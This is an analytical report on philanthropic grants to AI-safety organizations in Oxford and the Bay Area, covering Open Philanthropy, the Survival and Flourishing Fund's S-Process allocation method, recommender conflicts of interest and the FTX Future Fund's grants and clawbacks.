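| Organization | Grants by year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $500,000 (2016); $3,750,000 (2017); $150,000 (2018); $2,652,500 (2019); $7,703,750 (2020) | $14,756,250 |
| CHAI | $5,555,550 (2016); $11,355,246 (2021) | $16,910,796 |
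| CFAR | $1,339,000 (2016); $1,560,000 (2018); $375,000 (2020); $700,000 (2022) | $3,974,000 |
| Lightcone | $4,500,000 (2022); $3,000,000 (2023) | $7,500,000 |
| BERI | $403,890 (2017); $705,000 (2019); $150,000 (2020); $405,000 (2021); $4,891,555 (2022); $70,000 (2023); $713,000 (2024); $59,400 (2025) | $7,397,845 |
| Redwood Research | $9,420,000 (2021); $10,700,000 (2022); $5,300,000 (2023); $1,100,000 (2025) | $26,520,000 |
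| Alignment Research Center | $1,515,000 (2022) | $1,515,000 |
| FAR AI | $425,800 (2021); $1,188,193 (2022); $280,000 (2023); $3,125,750 (2024); $28,675,000 (2025) | $33,694,743 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5,160,000 (2022) | At least $5,160,000 |

The total of $117,428,634 is a minimum. The Center for AI Safety's row covers only its 2022 general support. BERI's row is also incomplete because Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* mentions an earlier grant from January 2019 without giving its amount. METR has no row because its staff still worked at the Alignment Research Center when Open Philanthropy made both of its grants to that center.

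CHAI presents the same problem as FHI. It belongs to the University of California, Berkeley, so its own grants are listed among the university's, alongside grants for housing research and unrelated AI laboratories. BERI also received money to help CHAI. The first such grant, of $403,890, appears in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*. Including the later collaboration grants, BERI received at least $2,235,050 for this purpose. That sum can go in CHAI's row or BERI's, but someone researching the two organizations separately could easily put it in both.

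Funding for a single lab can also be split between recipients within a few weeks. In January 2025, according to Good Ventures, BERI received $59,400 for the InterACT Lab, a research group at the university. The university received $775,000 for the same lab in February. A reader who counted only the BERI grant would miss 93% of the combined funding.

Some of BERI's projects were far from Berkeley. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research* describes a $40,000 grant for work led by a New York University professor. The table leaves out that grant, a 2021 biosecurity grant of $451,571, and another $40,000 grant for a collaboration with a researcher in Cambridge, England. It includes the summer fellowships at Stanford, which is in the Bay Area.

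CFAR's total excludes $340,000 for the European Summer Program on Rationality for the same reason. Open Philanthropy lists seven CFAR grants, none of them under its AI heading. Three of the others were for SPARC, a summer program for students. CFAR's connection to AI risk is weaker than Redwood's, and a strict count could leave CFAR out, which would lower the Bay Area total by at most 4%.

FAR AI received another $12 million in June 2024, which isn't in the table. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* explains that this money was for FAR AI's own grantmaking, so the research could happen anywhere, and counting it as Berkeley research would be a guess. Adding the same money again when the final recipients report it would count it twice. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* says the much larger 2025 grant pays for FAR AI's own expansion over three years.

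The way Open Philanthropy categorizes grants can bias a comparison of Oxford and the Bay Area. It gave FAR AI $280,000 for a shared office in Berkeley and filed the grant under AI. FHI's shared office in Oxford cost over six times as much, but Open Philanthropy filed that grant under building a community of people who work on catastrophic risks, so a search for AI grants misses it.

### The yearly series

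Awards of at least $1 million are enough to compare the two places over time, because they make up more than 90% of the money for both the Oxford institutes and the Bay Area. Leaving out smaller grants also keeps trivial differences in dating out of the series. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and GovAI has its own column because it left the university in 2021.

| Year | Oxford institutes | GovAI | Bay Area |
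|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | – | 6.6 |
| 2017 | 2.0 | – | 3.8 |
| 2018 | 15.4 | – | 1.0 |
| 2019–2020 | 4.9 | – | 10.4 |
| 2021 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 20.8 |
| 2022 | 4.1 | 0 | 25.8 |
| 2023 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 29.8 |

The years 2019 and 2020 share a row because one FHI grant could belong to either. The Bay Area figure for 2023 is too low, since it leaves out the Center for AI Safety's later grants.

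Oxford received far more than the Bay Area in 2018 and far less in 2025, but neither year is typical. FHI's package made up most of Oxford's 2018 total, and FAR AI's expansion grant made up almost all of the Bay Area's 2025 total. Each was meant to last three years. Spread evenly, that is about $4.1 million a year for FHI and $9.6 million a year for FAR AI.

The change around 2021 is better evidence of a shift. Open Philanthropy began giving Redwood large grants that year and renewed its support for CHAI, and in 2022 it added several other Bay Area groups. At Oxford, GPI received new grants every year from 2020 to 2023, so the widening gap came mainly from growth in Bay Area funding rather than a collapse in Oxford's.

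The apparent sharp drop in 2024 is partly due to the counting rules. Including FAR AI's $12 million for regranting would raise the Bay Area figure to $13.8 million, and several Oxford grants from earlier years were still running.

Of these awards, only those in the Oxford and GovAI columns count as transatlantic giving, and none is a direct flow.

### What the public database leaves out

Coefficient Giving publishes what it calls the "vast majority" of its grants. It usually takes a few months to add an entry and sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant first. The series above stops at 2025 because the 2026 total would still be rising.

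*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counted 226 public AI grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth about $400 million, and expected about $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 row above totals $38 million, so the organizations in these tables received roughly a tenth of the published AI grant money that year. The bulletin had no figure for Coefficient Giving's unpublished AI grants.

Unpublished grants are unlikely to be a random sample. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* gives three main reasons for withholding a grant: the recipient's safety, a request for privacy, and the risk that publicity would help political opponents. The last reason matters most here because a group that lobbies on AI policy may have good reason to hide its funding, while a university institute that publishes philosophy papers has little. The database is probably more complete for the Oxford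 institutes than for political work.

The records are also incomplete for grants to individuals. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual recipients on its grant pages and removed names from some older pages. The amounts are still listed, but without a name it is often impossible to tell whether the recipient worked in Oxford, Berkeley or somewhere else.

Even published rows can be incomplete. In a list of AI grants mostly from early 2025, Open Philanthropy left the amount blank for a project at the University of Texas at Austin. Most spreadsheets treat blank cells as zero when summing a column, so it is worth counting the blanks before trusting the total.

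### Checking the amounts elsewhere

Good Ventures' database is the easiest check on Open Philanthropy's records because anyone can download it as a single file with the date of each award. It isn't an independent source, since the two organizations describe the same grants, but differences between their records can reveal revisions.

For example, Open Philanthropy recorded four grants to Redwood in 2021 totaling $9,420,000, while Good Ventures recorded two totaling $8,790,000. Open Philanthropy may have added two small grants later and Good Ventures never updated its page. Or a different donor may have paid for those two, in which case the lower figure is correct for Moskovitz and Tuna's money. The $630,000 difference is only 2% of Redwood's total, so the count uses the larger figure, with a note about the discrepancy.

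Recipients' own records are a better check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Top Contributors* lists $15,925,143 from Open Philanthropy, which is $1,168,893 more than the table above. The most likely explanation is funding for AI Impacts, a group that studies how quickly AI will advance. Open Philanthropy paid AI Impacts' $100,000 grant in 2018 through MIRI, so MIRI would have recorded the money as income, although the database lists it under AI Impacts.

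The arithmetic supports this. Open Philanthropy lists a later AI Impacts grant of $364,893, and subtracting it from the gap leaves exactly $804,000. AI Impacts' general support grants from 2018, 2020 and 2023 total another $770,000. Together the four grants account for 97% of the gap, and an earlier grant from December 2016 could account for most of the rest. This is a good reason not to add MIRI's own figure to the database's entries for AI Impacts, though it doesn't prove that all the money went through MIRI, whose figures also include matching funds that a donor helped to raise.

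Tax filings, unlike the grant databases, show actual payments. American charities must report the grants they make each year, but a donor-advised fund's payments appear under the name of the charity that holds the fund, which can hide the donor. Cause IQ, which compiles these filings, shows that CFAR received $4,153,800 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022, described only as "Health".

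That description doesn't show who funded the payment. Lightcone was still a CFAR project at the time, and Open Philanthropy awarded it $4.5 million that September. The payment could be part of that award, or it could have come from SFF, which has a fund at the same foundation, or from both. The filing does confirm that the money reached CFAR, and SFF's own list is the next place to check for its source.

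## Reading the records of Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) account for only part of the $4,153,800 that CFAR received from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. SFF lists four grants for that year with CFAR as the receiving charity, worth $1,615,000 in total. Another $880,000 from the second half of 2021 may have arrived in 2022. Even if it did, about $1.7 million remains, most likely from Open Philanthropy's award to Lightcone.

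The list also shows that SFF's donors favored California much more strongly than Open Philanthropy did. Between 2019 and 2026, they awarded $5.4 million to Oxford institutes and Oxford-linked organizations and $41.3 million to the main Bay Area organizations, excluding matching pledges. That is almost eight dollars to the Bay Area for every dollar to Oxford, compared with about two to one for Open Philanthropy if GovAI counts as part of Oxford.

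Jaan Tallinn lets other people do much of the choosing, and the way SFF combines their opinions affects who gets the money. The eight-to-one ratio is therefore not a direct measure of his own preference.

### How the S-Process works

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", because software simulates what would happen if the donor deferred to different advisers. SFF calls the donor the "funder" and the advisers "recommenders". A round has seven steps:

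1. Every applicant is considered for a Speculation Grant, the advance payment described earlier. "Speculators", whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks, decide who gets one. In past rounds, over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated had one, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
2. SFF and the funder invite the recommenders, who must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant.
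3. Each recommender enters a marginal value function for each application. This is a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. It usually slopes down, because the first $100,000 might keep a charity open while the fifth pays for something less urgent.
4. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
5. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
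6. The software gives the recommenders turns at directing money, and each recommender's money goes wherever that person's curves put the highest value on the next dollar.
7. The funder can adjust the final amounts.

The budget isn't fixed in advance either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives an estimate of $10 million for the first round of 2023, but SFF distributed $21 million. The main rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 all went over their estimates too.

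### An example with invented numbers

In this invented example, a funder has $500,000 to give in slices of $100,000. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, are considering a lab, a forum and a think tank. The table shows the value each recommender puts on each applicant's first, second and third slice.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 9, 6, 2 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Forum | 7, 5, 1 | 4, 2, 0 |
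| Think tank | 2, 1, 0 | 10, 3, 1 |

The funder trusts Ana slightly more than Ben. The funder values letting Ana direct a first, second, third and fourth slice at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and letting Ben do so at 9, 5, 3 and 1. At each turn the software picks the recommender whose next slice the funder values more.

| Turn | Who directs the slice | Recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana (10 against 9) | Lab | Her highest value, 9 |
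| 2 | Ben (9 against 8) | Think tank | His highest value, 10 |
| 3 | Ana (8 against 5) | Forum | Its first slice (7) beats the lab's second (6) |
| 4 | Ana (6 against 5) | Lab | Its second slice (6) beats the forum's second (5) |
| 5 | Ben (5 against 4) | Think tank | Its second slice (3) beats the forum's second (2) |

The lab and the think tank get $200,000 each and the forum gets $100,000. Ana thinks little of the think tank, but it gets as much as her favorite because Ben is enthusiastic about it. If the funder had averaged the two sets of values and funded the five best slices, the forum would have received $200,000 and the think tank only $100,000. Taking turns therefore favors an applicant that one person loves over one that everybody quite likes.

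The fifth turn shows a weakness. Ben would have paid for the forum's first slice, which he values at 4, but Ana had already paid for it, so he could spend the money on his own favorite. A recommender who expects colleagues to fund a popular applicant has some reason to hold back.

The funder's influence is easy to miss. If the funder had trusted Ben a little less and given him only one turn, Ana would have directed the fifth $100,000 to the forum instead of the think tank, without the funder reading either application.

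In 2025, SFF added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of all the others', which gives popular second choices a better chance. That year it also had the algorithm favor applicants that accepted matching pledges, reasoning that the pledges would bring in outside money. An applicant that took a pledge may therefore be listed with a larger total than it would have had for a plain grant.

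### What Oxford received

The table leaves matching pledges out of the totals and combines donors. Its first two rows are Oxford institutes, and the rest are Oxford-linked.

| Recipient | Grants by year | Total | Matching pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | $248,000 (2020); $765,000 (2021) | $1,013,000 | – |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 (2025) | $311,000 | – |
| GovAI, after leaving FHI | $591,000 (2021); $121,000 (2023); $60,000 (2025); $552,000 (2026) | $1,324,000 | $970,000 |
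| Oxford China Policy Lab | $10,000 (2022); $253,000 (2023); $219,000 (2024); $480,000 (2025); $1,395,000 (2026) | $2,357,000 | $445,000 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $170,000 (2024); $60,000 (2025) | $230,000 | – |
| Forethought | $103,000 (2025) | $103,000 | – |
| Wytham Abbey | $76,000 (2023) | $76,000 | – |
| Future of Humanity Foundation | $10,000 (2020) | $10,000 | – |
| **Total** | | **$5,424,000** | **$1,415,000** |

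The two institutes received $1,324,000 between them. GovAI's total is exactly the same, which looks like a copying error but is a coincidence.

A search for "Future of Humanity Institute" would miss almost half of FHI's money. In 2021, $495,000 went to a "BERI-FHI Collaboration", through which BERI supported the institute's work. Another $270,000 was for GovAI while it was still part of FHI. The 2020 money was for FHI's Research Scholars Programme, and SFF lists the source of $218,000 of it only as "SAF".

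Some of the smaller rows are debatable. Wytham Abbey was a country house near Oxford that Effective Ventures ran as a conference venue, so its grant is "mixed" at best. The Future of Humanity Foundation is in the table because its name suggests a link to FHI. If there is no link, the total is $10,000 too high.

The Global Priorities Institute isn't on SFF's list, although Open Philanthropy gave it $17.6 million. This institute accounts for much of the difference between the two funders' ratios. Without it, Open Philanthropy's ratio would be nearly three to one, still far from SFF's.

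As before, the Oxford total leaves out CEA, whose teams received $534,000, and 80,000 Hours, which received $712,000. Adding both would raise it by 23%.

### What the Bay Area received

| Recipient | Grants by year | Total | Matching pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone and LessWrong | $260,000 (2019); $430,000 (2020); $1,935,000 (2021); $1,000,000 (2022); $2,143,000 (2023); $2,433,500 (2024); $661,000 (2025); $3,189,000 (2026) | $12,051,500 | $1,143,000 |
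| Alignment Research Center | $2,179,000 (2022); $3,247,000 (2023); $197,000 (2024) | $5,623,000 | – |
| FAR AI | $524,000 (2022); $3,555,000 (2023); $383,000 (2024); $200,000 (2025); $778,000 (2026) | $5,440,000 | $816,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $931,000 (2023); $2,468,000 (2024); $289,000 (2025); $135,000 (2026) | $3,823,000 | $357,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $420,000 (2023); $2,621,000 (2024); $772,000 (2025) | $3,813,000 | – |
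| CHAI | $779,000 (2020); $1,396,000 (2021); $168,000 (2022); $631,000 (2023) | $2,974,000 | – |
| Redwood Research | $1,274,000 (2022); $1,098,000 (2023) | $2,372,000 | – |
| CFAR | $260,000 (2019); $254,000 (2020); $1,207,000 (2021); $450,000 (2022); $5,000 (2026) | $2,176,000 | – |
| METR | $204,000 (2024); $120,000 (2025); $775,000 (2026) | $1,099,000 | $1,854,000 |
| BERI | $247,000 (2020); $60,000 (2023); $126,000 (2024); $549,000 (2026) | $982,000 | – |
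| MIRI | $883,000 (2020); $54,000 (2024) | $937,000 | $1,607,000 |
| **Total** | | **$41,290,500** | **$5,777,000** |

Lightcone and LessWrong together received more than twice as much as all the Oxford recipients combined. The Lightcone row excludes grants that Lightcone received for other people's projects. BERI's row covers only its general support, and CHAI's row includes the money that BERI received to help CHAI.

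In 2023 the Bay Area organizations received $12.1 million and Oxford received $450,000. In 2025 they received $2.0 million and $1.0 million respectively, which looks like a sudden swing toward Oxford.

Most of that swing comes from the counting rules. The total excludes another $3.4 million that Bay Area organizations received as matching pledges in 2025. The table also includes only the organizations introduced earlier, so it omits newer ones such as the AI Futures Project, a Berkeley forecasting group that received $1,535,000 that year. A table of every Bay Area recipient would be fairer for recent years, but it would no longer match the one for Open Philanthropy.

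About half of the Bay Area's money in 2024 came from outside the S-Process. That year SFF set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. The committee gave $1,920,000 to Lightcone and $2,300,000 to the two Center for AI Safety organizations, but nothing to the Oxford recipients in the table. A count based only on the round announcements would therefore have understated the funding gap between the two places.

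### Whose money it was

Tallinn gave most of the money on both sides, but SFF's list is not a list of Tallinn's donations.

| Source | Oxford | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $3,664,000 | $35,273,500 |
| SFF's donor-advised fund | – | $1,042,000 |
| Dustin Moskovitz, 2026 only | $1,246,000 | $4,110,000 |
| Jed McCaleb | $44,000 | $343,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $252,000 | $21,000 |
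| Others | $218,000 | $501,000 |

Tallinn's own ratio is nearly ten to one. It is almost exactly ten to one if the donor-advised fund's grants count as his, since he provided its starting money.

Tallinn also gives outside SFF. His overview for 2024 lists a total of $51 million, of which SFF expected to distribute $19.86 million in its main round. He provided another $2.7 million in a separate round for security features built into AI chips, and the Initiative Committee's grants add up to $16.6 million. These three amounts come to about $39 million, leaving roughly $12 million of the total that they do not account for.

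Part of that gap may arise because SFF and Tallinn assign the same grant to different years. But some of his giving certainly bypasses the recommenders. According to SFF, Tallinn made a "unilateral grant" to MIT in the second half of 2023, and SFF included the amount above its own recommendation in the round's total. Tallinn's overview is the better source for how much he gave, but SFF's list better identifies the recipients.

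The list starts in the third quarter of 2019, so it omits Tallinn's earlier gifts, and the totals above are a minimum for his giving. They probably understate his gifts to the Bay Area more than those to Oxford, because he found his early collaborators in the Bay Area. The recipients' own records, such as MIRI's list of top contributors, are the next source to check for the earlier years.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends funding for applicants beyond what Tallinn gave, in the hope that other donors will provide it. These amounts are suggestions, so counting them as awards would overstate the funding.

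### Who the recommenders were

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of that year's twelve recommenders, including the blogger Scott Alexander and 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd. In 2025 nine of the twelve agreed to be named. The three named in both years were Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and Irene Solaiman.

SFF divided its 2025 recommenders into three panels. The Main Track had six members, among them Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who once worked at FHI. The other two panels had three members each. The Freedom Track looked for ways to keep AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track looked for ways to help people with little power.

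The 2025 announcement breaks down each recommendation by panel, which the full list doesn't. These figures include matching pledges.

| Organization | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $0 | $12,000 | $154,000 | $144,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $351,000 | $230,000 | $43,000 | $96,000 |
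| Lightcone | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |

Neither GovAI nor the only Oxford institute in the round received a Main Track recommendation. Oxford's five recipients, including Forethought and Bostrom's group, received about 30% of the Fairness Track's money but only 3% of the Main Track's and 2% of the Freedom Track's. The Fairness Track was by far the smallest, at $1.8 million, compared with the Main Track's $15 million.

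More than half of GovAI's recommended funding came from the Synthetic Mean. This fits the example above, in which averaging helps an applicant that several people like but nobody puts first. Without the Synthetic Mean, GovAI would probably have received much less, although some of the real recommenders might then have given it more.

One round with twelve people is limited evidence, but it suggests that Oxford's small share of SFF money depends partly on whom SFF and Tallinn invite. A panel with more members like those on the Fairness Track might have recommended several times as much for Oxford, with the same donor and applications.

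### Conflicts of interest

The $1,607,000 pledge to MIRI was the largest in the 2025 round, and two of the twelve recommenders, Bourgon and Soares, ran MIRI. Someone who saw only the full list could reasonably suspect that they had helped their own employer.

The breakdown by panel makes that unlikely. The Main Track, where Bourgon and Soares both sat, accounts for $46,000, less than 3% of the total. Nearly all the rest came from the Freedom Track. The low figure could mean that the two stood aside, or that their four colleagues weren't keen. They could still have influenced the Freedom Track in discussion, since recommenders talk to each other and revise their curves.

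Most or all of the money also depended on MIRI raising outside money. The 2025 announcement divides the total into a Speculation Grant of $215,000 and a matching pledge of $1,392,000, while the full list marks the whole sum as a matching pledge. Both can be right, because SFF awarded some Speculation Grants that year on matching terms, and MIRI's may have been one of them.

SFF's public instructions for the 2026 round have no rule about what recommenders should do when their employer or a friend applies. The instructions allow recommenders to encourage organizations to apply and to bring in applications that no speculator has backed. SFF may have private rules, since recommenders do most of their work in meetings and in SFF's own software, but outsiders can't check whether anyone follows them. Outsiders also can't look for conflicts of interest among anonymous recommenders.

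A rule for recommenders would miss some of the closest ties. Andrew Critch set up SFF and helped design the S-Process. In the first half of 2021, SFF recommended $898,000 from Tallinn for "Dr. Andrew Critch at CHAI", 30% of the total in CHAI's row. BERI, where Critch volunteers as president, received $549,000 in 2026. In 2024, when Mowshowitz was a recommender, Tallinn gave him $200,000 through the Initiative Committee as an "unconditional gift".

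Lightcone is a similar case. It says on the website of its grantmaking platform, Lightcone Commons, that it helped develop algorithms and software that SFF and another program, Lightspeed Grants, have used to distribute over $100 million. Lightcone is also the largest recipient in either table.

These ties are public and not necessarily improper. The money is Tallinn's own, not the public's, and he knows these people well and may fund them because he trusts them. The ties matter more to anyone who treats an SFF grant as an independent judgment of quality, because some recipients helped build the system that awarded their grants.

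### Moskovitz joins in 2026

SFF's 2026 call for applications named only Tallinn as a funder and kept the three tracks and numbers of recommenders from 2025. Its terms let SFF share applications with other funders who might be interested.

Moskovitz appears alongside Tallinn in 70 of the 115 rows in the finished list. Adding up those rows gives each donor's share, which the round's headline total doesn't show.

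| Source | 2025 round | 2026 main round |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, outright | $24.6 million | $25.1 million |
| Tallinn, matching pledges | $9.7 million | $9.0 million |
| Moskovitz, outright | – | $29.0 million |
| **Total** | **$34.3 million** | **$63.1 million** |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million, about $500,000 more than the rows add up to. The difference probably comes from Speculation Grants that exceeded the final recommendations, since that excess came to a similar amount in 2025.

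Tallinn's contribution barely changed between the two years, so Moskovitz accounted for nearly all of the round's growth. Moskovitz gave more outright than Tallinn, through a process that Tallinn had paid to develop. Moskovitz's largest grant was $3,011,000 to Lightcone, which hadn't appeared in Open Philanthropy's records since 2023. His fifth largest went to the Oxford China Policy Lab.

The two donors did not agree on everything. If they had split every grant in proportion to their outright giving, Moskovitz would have paid about 54% of each, but he paid 94% of Lightcone's and nothing toward those for GovAI, METR or the Center for AI Safety. Tallinn paid about two-thirds of a $1.5 million grant to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development.

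Splits this uneven could mean that Moskovitz or his advisers picked grants one by one, which would make his grants a separate judgment about each recipient. They could also mean that he used the same recommenders as Tallinn but trusted some of them more or less than Tallinn did, which would change the amounts in the same way as giving Ben fewer turns. In that case, the two donors would partly be following the same advice. The list doesn't show which explanation is correct.

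Until 2025, a charity that listed both SFF and Open Philanthropy as funders had usually persuaded two sets of people. Since 2026, a charity with money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz may have persuaded only one set of recommenders. It is also more exposed if they change their minds, because both donors could cut their grants in the same round.

Moskovitz's $29 million could also be counted twice if it later appears in the Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving database under a different date or recipient. Anyone updating the count should search both databases for each 2026 amount before adding it.

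According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Tallinn and Moskovitz are now also both funding Lightcone Commons, which uses the same S-Process as SFF and plans four rounds a year. Its other initial funders include the Long-Term Future Fund. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one gave $3 million and the other $1 million, they would pay $75,000 and $25,000 of a $100,000 grant.

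Funders on the platform also pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 3% going to Lightcone Commons and 2% to the evaluators. On $10 million of grants, Lightcone would earn $300,000. That income would come from some of the same donors who already give Lightcone grants, but SFF's list wouldn't include it.

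## Reading the FTX Future Fund's grant list after its collapse

Many charities could not keep their grants from the FTX Future Fund, although they could keep those from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. The company behind the fund went bankrupt less than nine months after the fund launched, and the people winding up the company asked for the money back.

The fund's published list includes $13,940,000 for CEA and $2,000,000 for Lightcone. Effective Ventures, the charity CEA belonged to, later repaid everything it had received from FTX in 2022, and Lightcone repaid about half. The list still shows whom the fund wanted to support, but anyone who reads it like Open Philanthropy's database will credit Oxford-linked organizations with millions of dollars they gave back.

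The grant list gives only the amounts the fund announced. Each entry also needs the amount the fund paid before November 2022 and the amount the recipient returned, which have to come from court records and the charities' own statements.

### Staff grants and regrants

*Announcing the Future Fund* (FTX Future Fund, 2022), published on 28 February 2022, set out a plan to distribute at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Both figures describe planned spending, so they don't belong in a count of awards. By late June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022).

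| Program | Who chose | Awards | Total | Part for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led | The fund's staff | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |
| Open call | The fund's staff, from over 1,700 applications | 69 | $26 million | $5 million |
| Regranting | People outside the fund | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |

The fund's website listed grants on one page, which combined the first two rows, and regrants on another. An entry's wording usually shows which page it came from. Staff grants mostly begin "We recommended a grant", while regrants begin "This regrant will support".

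More than 100 regrantors had budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. Regrantors recommended promising people and projects to the fund, and its staff screened each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community. Staff usually replied within 72 hours. The fund based regrantors' pay partly on the amount and quality of their grants, and partly on whether its own staff later supported the same projects. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June.

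SFF's recommenders all assess one pool of applications, but a Future Fund regrantor could act alone. The regrantors were also anonymous, so an outsider can't check whether one of them funded a friend.

Regrantors may have had less influence on the fund's choices than these rules suggest. The staff, led by chief executive Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. But the staff were assessing their own program, and they might not have found all of those grants themselves.

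### Where the list survives

The fund's website is gone, but the Internet Archive saved the regrants page on 24 October 2022 and the grants page on 1 November, ten days before the bankruptcy. Smith (2022) gives both addresses in *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants that were made* and wonders whether the lists are complete. A reader who replied to Smith added up the entries and got $132,745,920.

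That sum almost exactly matches the $132 million the fund reported in June, so the saved pages probably omit most of what the fund approved between July and November. The regranting program was still running, and staff expected to make another $25 million of grants soon.

Summaries of the list need checking too. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* says about $32 million of the first 262 grants went to AI safety, but the fund's own figure for AI was $20 million. The wiki might be using a broader definition, since the fund filed some relevant grants under other headings. The fund's only staff-led AI grant was for $5 million, so it must have filed Lightcone's $2 million grant elsewhere. As with Open Philanthropy's records, filtering by "AI" would miss Lightcone, one of the main Bay Area recipients.

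### Entries for Oxford and the Bay Area

The amounts below are announcements, before any correction.

| Place | Recipient or purpose | Announced | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | CEA, general support | $13,940,000 | Staff |
| Oxford | Giving What We Can, general support | $700,000 | Staff |
| Oxford | A student's summer research at FHI | $7,500 | Staff |
| Bay Area | Ought, for an AI research assistant called Elicit | $5,000,000 | Regrantor |
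| Bay Area | Lightcone, for LessWrong, events and offices | $2,000,000 | Staff |
| Bay Area | Anca Dragan, University of California, Berkeley | $800,000 | Staff |
| Bay Area | Sergey Levine, University of California, Berkeley | $600,000 | Staff |
| Bay Area | AI Impacts, to repeat a survey of AI researchers | $250,000 | Regrantor |
| Bay Area | BERI, to hire a second operations employee | $100,000 | Staff |
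| Bay Area | AI safety summer residency in Berkeley | $60,000 | Regrantor |
| Bay Area | One person's summer of alignment research in Berkeley | $28,500 | Regrantor |

The Oxford entries total $14,647,500 and the Bay Area entries $8,838,500, but CEA, which this report excludes from Oxford's main total, accounts for 95% of the Oxford money. Giving What We Can, another Effective Ventures project, accounts for almost all the rest, and its work is encouraging people to pledge part of their income to charity, not AI. Without those two, only the student's $7,500 is left. That is a minimum for the university, because the table has no amount for a June 2022 grant to the Global Priorities Institute.

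Even the $7,500 is easy to miss, because the list names the student as the recipient and mentions FHI only in the description.

Of the Bay Area grantees, only Lightcone and BERI appear in the earlier tables for Open Philanthropy and SFF, so their $2.1 million is the figure to compare with those tables. Ought's $5 million, more than all the other Bay Area entries combined, shows how much one regrantor could matter.

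The table leaves out three entries whose location is unclear. The Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, was to spend $480,000 on two new staff and a summer institute in Oxford for law students from outside the United States, but the entry doesn't separate the two costs. BERI was to administer $155,000 for an AI competition at an international conference, but administering the money doesn't make the competition a Berkeley project. The largest of the three was $15 million for the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy to pass on. Some of that could have been meant for Oxford, but the list doesn't include the final recipients.

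### What the fund paid

Nobody has published a full list of the fund's payments. In January 2023, FTX's new managers were still struggling to total the company's gifts because they had gone through so many sources and agreements, according to AllSides' *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried’s Charitable Donations* (2023). FTX's lawyers eventually listed more than 1,200 charitable donations from the whole group of companies, compared with the Future Fund's 262 awards.

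Some of the announced money never arrived. The fund's staff resigned together in November 2022, saying they believed the fund could not honor grants it had already committed to. Longterm Wiki puts the unpaid commitments at about $160 million. That can't all come from the published list, which totals only $133 million and includes grants that charities did receive. The $160 million may be everything the fund had committed, paid or not, so it isn't a reliable figure to subtract from any total until a better source explains it.

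A few of the listed amounts were originally maximums. In June, Beckstead and colleagues described the AI Impacts award as "up to" $250,000 and the award for a summer program in machine learning safety as "up to" $490,000. The published list omits "up to" from both.

A recipient's statement or a claim in court is the most reliable evidence of payment. The spreadsheet should keep the amounts announced for Ought and the two Berkeley professors in a separate column marked "payment unconfirmed".

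### Effective Ventures, from announcement to zero

When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining property becomes an "estate" that administrators manage for the people it owes. The administrators can ask a court to reverse some payments the company made before it failed, which is called a clawback. A charity can face a clawback claim even if it took the gift in good faith and has already spent it.

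Announced grants to Effective Ventures total at least $14,640,000, the sum of the entries for CEA and Giving What We Can. Other entries may also count toward this total, because the list omits the charity that would receive each payment. If Longview's $15 million also went through Effective Ventures, the announced total would be $29.6 million.

The amount paid is much more certain. Effective Ventures, which has a British charity and an American one, reported in its announcement *EV updates* that the two had agreed to pay the estate $26,786,503. This was all the money they had received in 2022 from FTX and the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent body, so the net figure is zero.

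Other records support the total. *Habryka's Quick takes* cites a court motion for the American charity to settle for $22.5 million. The British charity returned $4,246,503, according to its regulator. Together these amounts come within $40,000 of the announced sum, and rounding in the American figure would explain the difference.

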